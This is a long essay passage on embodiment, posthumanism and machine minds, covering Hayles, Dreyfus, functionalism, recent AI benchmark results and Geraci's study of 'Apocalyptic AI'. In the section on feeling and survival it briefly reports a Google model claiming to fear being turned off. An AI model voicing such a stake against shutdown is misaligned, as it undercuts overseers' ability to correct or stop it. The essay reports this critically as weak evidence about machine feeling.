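Hayles calls the mistake she found in McCulloch's letter the "Platonic backhand". Every theorist must extract a simple pattern from the world's untidy variety. The mistake is to then treat the pattern as the original and the world as a flawed copy of it. McCulloch derived his logical neuron from real nerve tissue, then wrote as though nerve tissue were one imperfect example of the logic.

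The "Platonic forehand" works in the opposite direction and needs powerful computers. A programmer starts with a few simple rules and runs them until they produce something complicated enough to look like a world. Hayles found this in artificial life, a field that grew up in the 1980s. Its researchers wrote programs that copied themselves, mutated and competed, and some claimed that the programs were alive. That claim is plausible only to someone who already believes that life consists of a code, so that anything with the right kind of code is alive.

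Edward Fredkin, whom Noble also quoted, went further and proposed that the universe is itself a program. Hayles does not object to this as physics. She points out that atoms are mostly empty space, yet nobody has concluded from this that people could stop taking up room. In the same way, a universe made of information would still contain bodies, and people would still depend on them.

Hayles's account is convincing as a history of a habit of thought, and it explains why Moravec could expect his readers to follow him. It is less convincing as an account of where his own belief came from. His estimate of the brain's power counted computing operations, not Shannon's bits. Wiener also had a reason to think of people as patterns, and it did not depend on Shannon's theory or on telephone engineering. A living body constantly replaces its material, so whatever lasts from childhood to old age cannot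 simply be a particular collection of atoms.

### Four marks of the posthuman

By "posthuman" Hayles means a way of seeing people, whether or not anyone has altered their bodies. She gives it four marks, and offers the list as a suggestion, not a definition:

1. The pattern of information matters more than the material that carries it, so having a biological body is an accident of history.
2. Consciousness, which Western thinkers long regarded as the seat of identity, is a late product of evolution and only "a minor sideshow".
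3. The body is the first prosthesis that everyone learns to use, so replacing parts of it continues a process that began before birth.
4. Human beings can be joined seamlessly to intelligent machines, because no absolute line divides bodily existence from computer simulation.

Hayles considers the fourth the most important. She most wants to overturn the first, but she has much sympathy for the second. She had caught herself saying that her "sleep agent" wanted to rest while her "food agent" wanted her to go to the store.

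Moravec clearly accepts the first and fourth marks. The second, which treats consciousness as a sideshow, fits his view less well, because the surgeon in his scenario takes great care to preserve the patient's consciousness.

### The man, the woman and the machine

Hayles begins the book with Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. Hayles sees this test as the moment when intelligence became a matter of manipulating symbols and the body was disregarded. She calls Moravec's surgery the "Moravec test" and considers it the successor to Turing's. Turing's test was meant to show that machines can think, and Moravec's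 that they can house a human consciousness.

People who retell the story of Turing's imitation game usually leave out the woman. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, called the gender game "a red herring", because a man who successfully imitated a woman would prove nothing about his sex. Hayles replies that Turing presented the two games as parallel and never said one was a counterexample to the other. The game separates the body in the other room from the body that the interrogator imagines from the messages. Once the two can differ in sex, she argues, they can differ in other things that people had thought fixed, including whether they count as a thinking subject. She adds that Turing's own life showed the limits of words, because no skill at typed conversation could protect his body from the hormone treatment that a court ordered after convicting him for homosexuality.

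Turing's text supports neither reading very well. He used the first game as a standard of comparison, asking whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often with the machine as with the man. Gender therefore matters to the test and is not a red herring, but that does not mean the two games prove the same thing. Hayles also says that, for Turing, fooling the interrogator proves that machines can think. Turing was more cautious, and offered the game as a replacement for a question he thought too meaningless to discuss. He hid the players' bodies because he did not want to penalize a machine for failing to "shine in beauty competitions". Near the end of the paper, he suggested that researchers might give a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English as they would teach a child. Hayles's account fits what many later researchers took from the test better than it fits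 what Turing believed.

### The owner who never dies

The liberal humanist subject is a person understood as a rational individual who owns himself and acts by conscious choice. Hayles takes the idea from the political theorist C. B. Macpherson, who found in Hobbes and Locke the view that each individual is the "proprietor of his own person or capacities" and owes society nothing for them. Because an owner is separate from what he owns, the liberal subject possesses a body rather than being one. Hayles argues that this made it possible to treat a description of educated white men as a description of human beings in general. She illustrates this attitude to the body with a remark by a woman with anorexia, who described her body as a kingdom in which she was "the absolute dictator".

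Cybernetics could have undermined this picture, since it described people as systems of feedback with no clear boundary and no inner self in control. Hayles says Moravec instead used it to preserve the autonomous liberal subject and extend its privileges into the posthuman. In his story, "you" decide to have the operation, "you" wake up in the new machine, and the reward for technical mastery is immortality.

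Hayles's charge fits Moravec's operating-theatre scene better than the merging of selves he expected afterwards, which a self-owning individual would hardly want. But the new body was more likely than the merger to attract readers, and for them her description is accurate.

Hayles does not want to rescue the liberal subject. "I do not mourn the passing", she writes, of a concept so bound up with domination and oppression. She dreams of another kind of posthuman, who uses information technology without expecting unlimited power or "disembodied immortality", accepts having to die, and knows that human life depends on a complicated material world. She takes her model from Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation on large ships and found that the crew work out the ship's position together, using charts, instruments and pocket calculators. When the steering failed on one vessel, the crew arrived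 at a new way of dividing the work before any of them could have described it. Hayles believes that people have always thought with the help of things outside their bodies, and that computers extend the practice.

### Can a mind change carriers?

Hayles objects to the dream of escaping the body on the grounds that "for information to exist, it must always be instantiated in a medium". This is true, but Moravec never denied it. Songs need a medium too, and people have moved them from paper to vinyl to computer files. A mind's need for some material does not show that it must keep the material it has.

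Functionalism, which the American philosopher Hilary Putnam developed in the 1960s, turns this into a theory of mind. It holds that a mental state is defined by what it does. Pain, for example, is whatever state is usually caused by bodily damage and in turn causes distress, wincing and a wish for it to stop. Anything with states related in the right way would have a mind, whatever it was made of. Putnam wrote in 1975 that people could be made of Swiss cheese "and it wouldn't matter". A functionalist can agree with Hayles that no mind exists without matter and that Shannon's measure ignores meaning. The copy is supposed to preserve the causes and effects inside the brain, and if those gave the original's thoughts their meaning, they should give the copy's thoughts meaning too.

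Hayles can answer by asking which causes and effects have to be copied. Teuber's objection to McCulloch applies here. Two systems can match in a diagram of firing neurons and differ in everything the diagram leaves out, including hormones, muscles and the chemistry of the cells. Hayles says that a model could correspond exactly to a living body only if it were "as complex and noisy as reality itself". The functionalist may reply that the copy need not be exact, since people survive fevers, drink and the loss of many brain cells. Moravec had also already allowed for a simulated body. The disagreement is then about how much detail matters, which experiments might settle but a history of cybernetics cannot.

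MacKay's theory gives her a second answer. If information is a change in a particular receiver, a memory is not like a file that any machine could open. This argument works well against Marvin Minsky, who suggested in a 1996 lecture that it would soon be possible to extract people's memories and put them on computer disks "intact and unchanged". It is weaker against Moravec, because his surgeon copies the whole brain, so the receiver moves along with the memories.

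Some knowledge may not be in the brain alone. In *Posthuman Pleasures*, a 2000 review of Hayles's book, the philosopher Dennis Weiss picks out her example of waving goodbye. A wave is a habit that repetition has built into an arm. Someone can draw or describe it, but the result is a sign for a wave, not the habit itself. A robot with an arm could also learn to wave, but the example shows that a new body would bring new habits, so a person who moved into one would probably change.

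Hayles's own view of thinking makes it hard for her to go further than that. The philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room, following a rule book to answer questions in Chinese without understanding a word, and concluded that a computer does not understand either. Hayles approves of Hutchins's reply that the whole room knows Chinese, even though Searle himself does not know it. But if a room containing a man, a rule book and baskets of paper can know Chinese, thinking does not require living tissue in every part. She can still say that a different collection of parts would think differently, but this is a weaker claim than that a mind cannot be moved.

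Hayles uses Janet Freed's transcripts to show that words need a material carrier, but the transcripts also show that words can change carriers, from speech to tape to typescript to print. Some of what was on the tapes was lost, and Mead complained that the printed volumes also left out posture, gesture and intonation. Whether the volumes are good copies depends on what a reader wants from them. The surgeon's patient wants to keep everything that makes life worth living, and nobody can yet tell the surgeon what that includes.

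Functionalism is also insufficient for Moravec's argument, because it is an account of what makes something a mind, not of what makes it the same person as somebody else. A functionalist could believe that the machine beside the operating table has thoughts and feelings and also that the patient has died. Moravec therefore needs pattern identity as well, which neither functionalism nor information theory supplies.

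### What Weiss thought she had lost

Weiss, who taught at York College of Pennsylvania, found Hayles's history persuasive but was much less satisfied with the version of the posthuman she preferred. One of his complaints is that her own account brings dualism back. She describes bodies as noisy, unruly and resistant, and says that abstract patterns can never fully capture them, which again makes body and pattern look like opposites. This criticism seems too harsh. An abstract pattern can leave out much of a body, as a map leaves out most of a landscape, without implying that the body contains a separate kind of substance.

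Weiss is more convincing about Hayles's use of science. Hayles holds that observers help to make what they observe, and criticizes cyberneticists who forgot this. Yet she treats the findings of cognitive science and evolutionary psychology as revealing what the self is really like. She admits that evolutionary psychologists' models reflect the computers around them, but still relies on their picture of the body. Weiss also notices that her "sleep agent" and "food agent" are the sort of borrowed metaphor she warns against.

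Weiss's most serious objection is that Hayles neglects choice. She calls conscious control an illusion and takes pleasure in people and machines being joined. Weiss replies that losing one's boundaries can be terrifying for someone who has not chosen it, even if it can be a pleasure for someone who has, and asks whether it matters "who or what is doing the assembling". He cites Jane Flax, a therapist and theorist, who observed that patients without a stable core self do not experience fragmentation as freedom. Hayles said early in the book that agency and choice deserved serious attention, but Weiss thinks she never gave them that attention. Her own argument needs them, since she urges readers to decide what the posthuman will mean before it is too late, and only people who can make decisions can do that.

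Weiss adds that Hayles offers too few alternatives. A reader can reject Macpherson's self-owning individual without seeing the self as a collection of agents. David Hume and William James had described looser conceptions of the self long before cybernetics, and the philosopher Charles Taylor held that people make sense of themselves by telling a coherent story of their lives. That kind of self could have a body and make choices without being treated as property.

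### Wrestling with transhumanism

About a decade after *How We Became Posthuman*, Hayles returned to the subject in *H-: Wrestling with Transhumanism*, an essay for Metanexus. Transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings and overcome ageing and death through technology, had grown out of circles such as Max More's Extropians. She compares it to "an obsessive and very neurotic lover" with whom she keeps trying to break up. She says she had "naively thought" that her book would end the movement by exposing the mistake about information. But the movement had many more followers than before, and she now accepts that not every version of it depends on that mistake. Someone can hope to live to 200 in a repaired body, for example, without holding any view about Shannon's theory of information.

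Her new objection is that transhumanists consider the individual and leave out nearly everybody else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote of making anti-ageing technologies "widely available". Hayles asks what that would do to population, to limited resources and to the young people who would have to support the old. She also asks who could afford the technologies, and what would happen to those who could not. Dery asked Moravec a similar question about people without computers.

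Hayles looks for the missing people in science fiction about parents and children. Moravec expected humanity to accept intelligent machines as its offspring. In Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, humans enslave their artificial successors and cling to any sign of their own superiority. In James Patrick Kelly's story "Mr. Boy", a mother has had her body rebuilt as a three-quarter-size Statue of Liberty, and her son lives inside it. He eventually learns that she died years ago and has been managing his life as an upload, which is not legally a person in the story.

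Novels can reveal questions that a forecaster overlooked, even though they cannot show what would happen. They do not always support Hayles's earlier argument, however. She cites Greg Egan's *Permutation City*, in which an uploaded man cannot bear learning that he has become a program, and others like him try to kill themselves within fifteen minutes of waking. For them to despair, uploading must have worked well enough to produce people capable of feeling it.

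Hayles agrees with the transhumanists that human beings and their tools have always shaped each other, a claim she finds "virtually irrefutable," and she credits the movement for asking where that process is going. Her questions about who pays and who is left behind also carry more weight than her earlier argument in one respect, because they would become more urgent if the functionalists were right and uploading succeeded.

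## Does intelligence need a body?

The critics often said that minds need bodies, but they meant different things by it. Some held that nothing without a body can deal intelligently with the range of human affairs. Others suspected that a machine without a living body might solve every problem without being conscious. Still others denied that a particular person could move to a different body and remain that person. These claims are independent. A machine could run the world without being conscious, and a conscious machine might still not be the same person as the patient in Moravec's thought experiment.

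Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, made the strong form of the claim about competence. Dery came closest to the claim about consciousness, though he said only that nobody knew how consciousness depends on the body. Midgley leaned towards the claim about survival when she preferred Aquinas's view of soul and body to the comparison of people with programs. In a 1992 essay, Hayles replied to Moravec that no human had yet lived "even a few seconds without a body". That is true, but it isn't evidence about machines. By 1999 she held that different bodies make different minds, which is weaker than any of the three claims because a different mind could still be competent and conscious.

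### Dreyfus and the problem of relevance

Brey recounts in *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001) that artificial intelligence got its name at a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, and that its founders assumed a computer's logical operations could be arranged to imitate thought. Dreyfus believed they were repeating an old philosophical mistake. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he wrote that people who expect to capture all intelligent behaviour in a program must explain intelligence without mentioning the body, because the computer "clearly hasn't one". Like Genevieve Lloyd after him, he traced this habit of thought from the Greeks to Descartes.

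Dreyfus's argument is mainly about relevance. Someone making tea in a friend's kitchen ignores nearly everything in the room. A programmer could write rules about which facts matter, but each rule would hold only in some situations. The program would then need more rules for when to apply the first ones, and so on without end. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) quotes Pascal on principles "so fine and so numerous" that people must take them in at a glance.

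Dreyfus thought people don't need endless rules because they have needs and bodily skills. Thirst makes the kettle matter before any reasoning begins. Skills, unlike rules, also transfer to new movements. A person who can sign their name with a pen can write it a metre high on a wall, using different muscles, without working out new instructions for the arm. A computer with neither needs nor bodily skills would have to get everything from explicit descriptions, and Dreyfus didn't think anyone could finish writing them.

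Some of his other arguments aged badly. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the MIT computer scientist Papert (1968) mocked Dreyfus's suggestion that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its robot arm had won 13 of 29 table-tennis matches against people. But Dreyfus's argument about relevance did not depend on speed. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he granted that a list of the field's failures could not show that intelligent machines were impossible, and asked optimists to show how the human context "can either be ignored or programmed". According to the abstract of *Mind Over Machine*, he thought that machines with human-like intelligence would need "bodies more or less like ours" and a society more or less like ours.

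The second requirement started a long argument between Dreyfus and the British sociologist Harry Collins. In *Embedded or embodied?*, Collins accepted many of Dreyfus's predictions but not his explanation of them. According to Guo's *The Body-Related Controversy in Embodied Cognition*, Collins put social practice at the core of human thought, where Dreyfus had put the body.

Douglas Lenat, who led the Cyc project, and Hubert Dreyfus both discussed Madeleine J., a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth, had cerebral palsy and had never used her hands, yet she was witty and very well informed, mostly from books that other people had read to her. Lenat took her as evidence that common sense can come from words. Dreyfus replied that she still had feelings and a body that other people moved about in the world. Sacks's account partly supports both views. Madeleine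 had learned a great deal about the world before she could explore it by touch, but touch also taught her things that the books had not. When nurses left her food slightly out of reach, she groped for a bagel, and within a year she was modelling heads in clay.

### What systems without bodies can do

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next fragment of text from an enormous amount of human writing. Developers now also train the models on images and reward successful answers and actions. Dreyfus had offered the optimists two options, to ignore the human context or to program it, but the models instead picked up much of it from what people had written. By 1992 Dreyfus had considered networks that learn from examples. He thought they would generalize as people do only if they shared human needs and emotions and had a similar body.

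Recent results count heavily against the view that intelligence needs a body. When the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, appeared in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it. The technology outlet QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. Dreyfus might have conceded mathematics, since it is the most formal of subjects. ARC-AGI-3 tests his argument more directly, because players must discover what matters in unfamiliar video games without instructions. People can solve all of the games, but the best AI score in March 2026 was about 0.5%. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions.

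Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with supporting software that used features designed by OpenAI, so the result depends a good deal on the software around the model. A small video game is also much more orderly than a kitchen. AI agents still struggle with open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. If the agents failed because they misjudged what mattered, Dreyfus would have expected it, but two cases cannot show that a body would have helped.

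Robots have not led progress in AI, although they should have if general competence grows out of bodily skill. DeepMind's table-tennis robot beat every beginner it faced and lost to every advanced player. In April 2025 the California company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not encountered in training, though they often made mistakes. Part of the training data came from the web, outside the robots' own experience, and it helped them deal with unfamiliar objects.

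These results refute the claim that competent intelligence always needs a human-like body, unless "competent" means "good at everything people do". They leave open whether a body would help. To find out, researchers could train two models that differ only in that one has long experience of controlling a robot, then compare them on tasks that involve no movement, such as planning a project or settling a dispute. Dreyfus's view would gain support if the robot-trained model did better and no amount of extra training text closed the gap.

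In *Glamour muscles* (2023), Beaulieu and Kriegman doubt that movement alone would make a machine intelligent. They argue that choosing an action in physical space is in principle the same kind of problem as choosing one in language, and that robots, like image classifiers, are useful for particular jobs. In their view, living bodies are special because they resist their own destruction and keep revising what they are, and a robot may be able to walk without doing either.

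### Borrowed experience

Dreyfus's defenders can reply that language models learn from text written by people with bodies. Somebody had to taste lemons before anyone could write that they are sour. This is part of the grounding problem, which *Embodied AI*, an essay in the electronic book review, describes as the challenge of connecting symbols to the real world.

An example of Hayles's shows how the borrowing works. In The Good Robot's *Symbiosis From Bacteria to AI with N. Katherine Hayles* (2025), she said that a kindergartner could stack up a few coins and measure the stack with a ruler, while an AI would find its height an inexplicable puzzle. But the United States Mint publishes the thickness of its coins. For three pennies, a dime and a nickel, the answer is

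$$3 \times 1.52 + 1.35 + 1.95 = 7.86 \text{ mm}$$

A program can do that sum without ever touching a coin, although somebody at the Mint had to measure one.

Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how much bodily knowledge gets into language in this way. Their paper, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, appeared in Nature Human Behaviour. They asked models from OpenAI and Google to rate about 4,442 words that people had already rated in two surveys, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. Some ratings were for qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Others were for how much people experience it through each sense, or through actions of the hand, mouth or foot.

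The models' ratings matched people's best on qualities that have little to do with the senses, less well on sensory qualities, and least on bodily action. Models trained on images as well as text came closer to people on the visual ratings. This suggests that at least part of the gap came from missing data that a camera could supply, rather than from the lack of a living body. The models were several generations older than Astra, so the size of the gap may have changed.

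*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh et al., 2024) found more sensory information in language than the previous study did. Models were asked how similar pairs of colours, sounds and tastes were. Their answers correlated with people's judgements in all six kinds of test and reproduced the colour wheel, in which violet lies next to red although the two are at opposite ends of the spectrum. In this study, a model trained on images was not reliably better on colour than one trained on text. Judging how alike two colours are is a narrower task than saying how people use their feet, which may explain why the two studies leave such different impressions.

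The reply that models borrow experience from people with bodies is correct about where most of their knowledge comes from, but it weakens Dreyfus's claim. Dreyfus said that an intelligent system needs a body, while the reply implies only that somebody needed one at some point. People also borrow experience. Most people who know that Antarctica is cold have never been there. Even the weaker claim fails in some formal subjects, such as chess. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human, starting from the rules and playing only against itself.

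Some philosophers and cognitive scientists object that language is a way of acting with other people, so no amount of text could contain all of it. They may be right that the models' command of language is incomplete, but a person with an incomplete command of English can still speak it well enough to run a company.

### Hayles on bacteria and language models

Hayles moved away from the question of whether machines can think without bodies. In the 1990s she noticed that artificial-life researchers were split between those content with simulations and those who insisted on physical robots. In *Bacteria to AI* (2025) she sided with neither group, instead separating cognition from consciousness and looking for cognition almost everywhere.

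Hayles defines cognition as "a process that interprets information within contexts that connect it with meaning". Her essay *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)*, in the *Modes of Cognition* series, turns this definition into five tests: sensing, interpreting, responding flexibly, anticipating and learning. Tree-frog embryos seem to show the flexibility she has in mind, because they can hatch early when a snake attacks, sometimes from eggs already in its mouth. In an 1853 experiment, frogs without brains wiped acid from their bellies with one leg, and used the other if the experimenter had cut off the first. Hayles counts this as an automatic response, not cognition, because the frogs neither anticipated nor learned anything.

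Hayles thinks language models pass a modified version of these tests. She describes their situation with the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word *Umwelt*, the world that an animal's senses and needs make available to it. A dog's umwelt has more smells than a person's, but both can include a squirrel. In an interview with Love & Philosophy, Hayles said that everything that exists has a body of some kind, but that an AI system's body is fundamentally different from a human one. The system has no awareness of the servers it runs on. It has a "conceptual umwelt" made from human writing, and this partly overlaps with the human world.

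Hayles explains the overlap with an example from word statistics, in which a model may learn that grapes are to purple as cherries are to red. Other species would see those colours differently, so the model has learned a fact about human eyes from the text. Large differences remain. Language models don't breathe, whereas people fit their words to their breath, as she told Damiani (2025) in *When We Became Posthuman*, and poetry draws on this when a reader speaks it aloud or silently.

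Hayles's own experiment is weak evidence. In October 2024 she questioned ChatGPT 3.5, already an old model, about Henry James's story *The Figure in the Carpet*. It mistakenly gave the young critic the novelist's name, then produced an account of selfhood in the story that she would have given an A. Critics have written a great deal about the story, so it is hard to tell how much of the answer was new. Hayles admitted to Damiani that parts of her book were already obsolete, and *Hayles, N. Katherine, Bacteria to AI*, a friendly BSLS review, also describes the material on GPT-3 as slightly dated.

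Hayles also has to loosen the tests to include language models. A bacterium senses the sugar near it now, whereas the "environment" she attributes to a language model is mostly text it was trained on earlier. And if everything that exists has a body, having one can't explain why some things think and others don't. Hayles does keep the most defensible claim in her 1999 book, that a mind's material and history affect what it is like, but she gives up any suggestion that machines can't be minds because they lack bodies like ours.

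### Cayley's objection

John Cayley, a poet who has written computer programs as literature for decades and whose work Hayles has analysed, thinks she credits machines with too much. He shares her wish to stop treating human thinking as unique among living things, but he doubts that an inert, purely formal process with no definite body could have a world of its own.

One of Cayley's examples is a short program that prints 256 words chosen at random from its own code. He was reading the philosopher Henri Bergson when he wrote it, and the output prompted new thoughts about Bergson. But those thoughts were his own. The program had only rearranged strings of characters, which became words when he read them. He says the same of a language model, which breaks text into fragments, often parts of words, and converts them into numbers. People and programs depend on each other to produce a readable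 text, but Cayley disagrees with Hayles that they form a single thinking system.

Cayley adds that a trained model is a snapshot that does not live through time, unlike a person, who writes at a moment in life that will not come back.

The point about fragments would also count against human thought, because nobody has found whole words in nerve cells, and Cayley says that his own thoughts seldom come to him as words. A random list is also a poor guide to what happens inside a large network. Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network on written records of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. It learned to make legal moves, with an error rate of about 0.01%. The researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position,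 the network's moves changed to suit the new board, so it had built something that worked like a picture of the game.

That result is evidence against the idea that such programs only shuffle words. Hayles needs it too, since she writes in the same essay that ChatGPT has no model of the world, only one of language. It only partly answers Cayley, because an Othello board is as formal as the program. Similar experiments on models that deal with people and physical objects would show how far the finding extends.

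His argument about time is weaker for the newer agents, which work for hours, read the results of their actions and change their plans. But they still do not grow old or risk harm from the cold, and Cayley thinks that language gets its feeling from bodies that the world can nurture or threaten. He and Hayles could agree on everything a model does and still disagree on this point, because it does not concern competence.

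### Feeling and survival

Tests of competence measure what a system does, so they are poor evidence about whether it feels anything. Asking the system does not help much. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, published a conversation in which the company's LaMDA model claimed to feel joy and to fear being turned off. ChatGPT told Hayles that it had no consciousness. Both models learned from text by people who often describe their feelings, and developers can train a model to make either claim. Hayles believes that present systems have a kind of awareness but not human consciousness. She argues that trees and bacteria show that cognition can exist without consciousness, so an intelligent machine need not be conscious.

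Scientists disagree about whether consciousness requires a body. In *Being You* (2021), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that conscious experience arises from the brain's work of keeping the body alive. If so, a language model would not be conscious, however well it did in exams. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues started by assuming that the right computations would be enough. They drew 14 signs of consciousness from scientific theories and found no strong candidate among the systems of the time. One of the signs was embodiment, but they defined it as tracking how one's actions affect what one senses, which a program could do with a simulated body.

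People with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious though they can move little more than their eyes, so consciousness does not require a constant ability to act on the world. But their hearts and hormones still affect their brains, and Seth's view is about that connection. Settling the matter would require a theory that correctly predicts when consciousness appears and disappears in people and animals, and that explains whether regulating a living body is essential to consciousness or only how evolution happened to produce it, and nobody has such a theory yet.

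Language models are even less relevant to survival, because they are not copies of anybody. A more relevant case is Ian Waterman, an Englishman who lost all sense of touch and position below the neck after an illness at 19 and taught himself to move again by watching his limbs. The loss changed his life without making him somebody else. But he kept his brain and the rest of his living body, while Moravec's patient loses both.

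That patient could learn from an experiment how much uploading would change someone's character, habits and memories. This would test the moderate form of the claim, that a person in a very different body would soon become very different, but not the strong form. If the machine woke up and sincerely insisted that it was the patient, that would not decide between pattern identity and body identity, because we would expect it to say so on either view.

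## Does a believer's motive count against the forecast?

Midgley and Noble thought people believed in machine succession because they wanted what religion used to promise. Dery thought believers wanted to be rid of their bodies, and several feminist critics thought believers were pursuing an old male ideal. These are arguments from motive, which cast doubt on a belief by explaining why people would hold it whether or not it were true. An engineer who fears death, for example, would find uploading attractive even if it were impossible.

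In *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), Sigmund Freud explained religious belief as a product of wishes. He called a belief an illusion when a wish plays a large part in producing it, but added that an illusion need not be false. His example is a middle-class girl who believes that a prince will come and marry her, which has occasionally happened. Her wish explains why she believes it, but finding out whether it is true requires evidence about the prince.

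### What an enthusiast's word is worth

Suppose a listener thinks machine succession has a 20% chance of happening, and then hears an enthusiast predict it. How far the listener should move depends on how much likelier the enthusiast would be to predict it if it were coming than if it were not. A strong motive brings those two probabilities close together. If they are 0.9 and 0.85, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

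$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.85} = \frac{0.18}{0.86} \approx 0.21$$

So the prediction raises a probability of 20% only to about 21%. A prediction from a roboticist who dreaded the prospect would be stronger evidence. If she would predict it with probability 0.5 if it were coming and 0.1 if it were not, her prediction would raise the same 20% to about 56%.

If an enthusiast would predict machine succession whether or not it was coming, a listener who thinks it 20% likely has no reason to change that estimate. The listener should lower it only if the enthusiast would be more likely to predict succession when it was *not* coming, and wishful thinking alone does not have that effect. A critic who argues that machine succession is probably false because people want it to be true is therefore claiming more than the motive supports.

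The motive also discredits only the enthusiast's testimony. Moravec offered other evidence, such as the falling price of computing, and he could record prices correctly even if he longed to live forever. His wishes could more easily have affected his guesses, including the factor of 10,000 between retina and brain and his confidence that somebody would find the software. Knowing his motive is a good reason to check those guesses first.

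Motive also reduces how much the number of believers counts as evidence. Ten enthusiasts like the one in the example would raise the probability from 20% to about 31% if each had reached the conclusion independently. If they had all taken it from *Mind Children*, the last nine would add very little.

Researchers can sometimes test whether a motive has distorted a forecast. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) compared dated predictions of human-level AI with the forecasters' life expectancies. They found no tendency to predict that it would arrive just in time to save the forecaster from dying, although futurists have a reputation for this. In 1998, Moravec himself estimated a date when he would be nearly ninety. Armstrong and Sotala did find that more than a third of the predictions fell 15 to 25 years after the forecaster made them, which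 is a reason to distrust the dates but is unrelated to fear of death.

### Geraci's comparison with the apocalypses

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, made the fullest later test of the religious reading. He called the hope for superintelligent machines and uploaded minds "Apocalyptic AI" and compared the books of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian texts, including 4 Ezra, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements of the ancient writings: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so they can live there in purified bodies. In the robotics books, the alienation comes from slow learning and early death, the new world is one of computation, and machines supply the new bodies. Both groups of writers thought the change was near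 and certain, the ancient ones because of God and the modern ones because of evolution.

This comparison is more exact than Noble's, because Geraci said in advance what would count as a match. Some of the matches are striking. Moravec expected future machines to bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail. On his theory of pattern identity, such a simulation would be as good as the original person. Fear of death explains a wish to avoid dying better than it explains a roboticist's plan for a general resurrection. Other writers match less closely. The British engineer Kevin Warwick, for instance, expected people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains.

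Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, admitted that nobody could have predicted the wish for uploading from a study of ancient Christianity. He saw the connection only afterwards, which makes it weaker evidence that the wish came from Christianity. His comparison with Japan strengthens the case somewhat. Shinto priests held rites when factories installed their first robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, but Geraci did not find the same promise of escape from the body in popular books about Japanese robotics. If religious background shapes what people hope for from robots, those hopes should differ between countries with different religious traditions, as they did here. But two countries are a small sample, and Japan and the United States differ in much besides religion.

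Geraci also investigated whether roboticists believed any of it. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. Many older staff had read *Mind Children*, while graduate students often knew the ideas from science fiction. In a survey he advertised on a website for robot hobbyists, 30% of respondents had read at least one of the books. He concluded that Western robotics research mostly does not depend on the religious promises, which counts against Noble's account of what drives technology.

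Geraci found more influence outside the laboratory. For his book *Apocalyptic AI* he interviewed users of Second Life, an online world where transhumanists held seminars. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on the first graduate programme at Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped found in California. Geraci also traced the ideas to conferences sponsored by the US National Science Foundation and to Congress, where Kurzweil spoke in favour of a bill to fund nanotechnology. He credits Kurzweil and other advocates with getting Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology. That claim is harder to establish, since a legislator could vote for the funding to get better materials and medicines, without any interest in uploading.

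Geraci used the parallel mainly to explain why the ideas spread, and wrote that they mattered "whether or not they are plausible". In *Engineering Prophecies* (2018), he went further, observing that no apocalyptic vision had yet come true and asking why anyone should believe the latest ones. Unlike an argument from motive, this argument from track record can lower the probability of a forecast. In *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world. If machine succession were simply the next item after 200 failures, a standard rule of thumb would give it a 1 in 202 chance of coming true.

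But most of the prophets on that list relied on scripture or visions. Geraci granted that progress in computing can be measured, which he thought made it a more promising basis for a forecast than a dream. The list is also biased, because if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would have been left to record it. Geraci's better objection was about the evidence. He argued that exponential growth cannot continue forever, and that the step from warehouse robots to godlike machines was much larger than Moravec and Kurzweil admitted. He also thought that Moravec's vision looked little closer in 2018 than in the 1980s. That is still true of uploading, but later results in mathematics and in unfamiliar games make it hard to say the same of machine intelligence.

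### What transhumanists answered

Giulio Prisco, an Italian transhumanist whose essays Geraci had quoted, gladly accepted the label. Prisco (2010), in *Book Review*, recalled joining the Extropians' mailing list in the late 1990s and thinking that he had found "a powerful new religion for the new millennium", a thought he kept to himself for fear that they would throw him out. His one complaint was that Geraci made too much of dualism. Prisco regarded brains as good physical machines that engineers might one day improve on, and wrote, "We don't hate our biological bodies and brains". Someone can want a better body without thinking that mind and matter are separate, so his reply works for his own position, though less well for Moravec, who had used the word "dualism" in a title.

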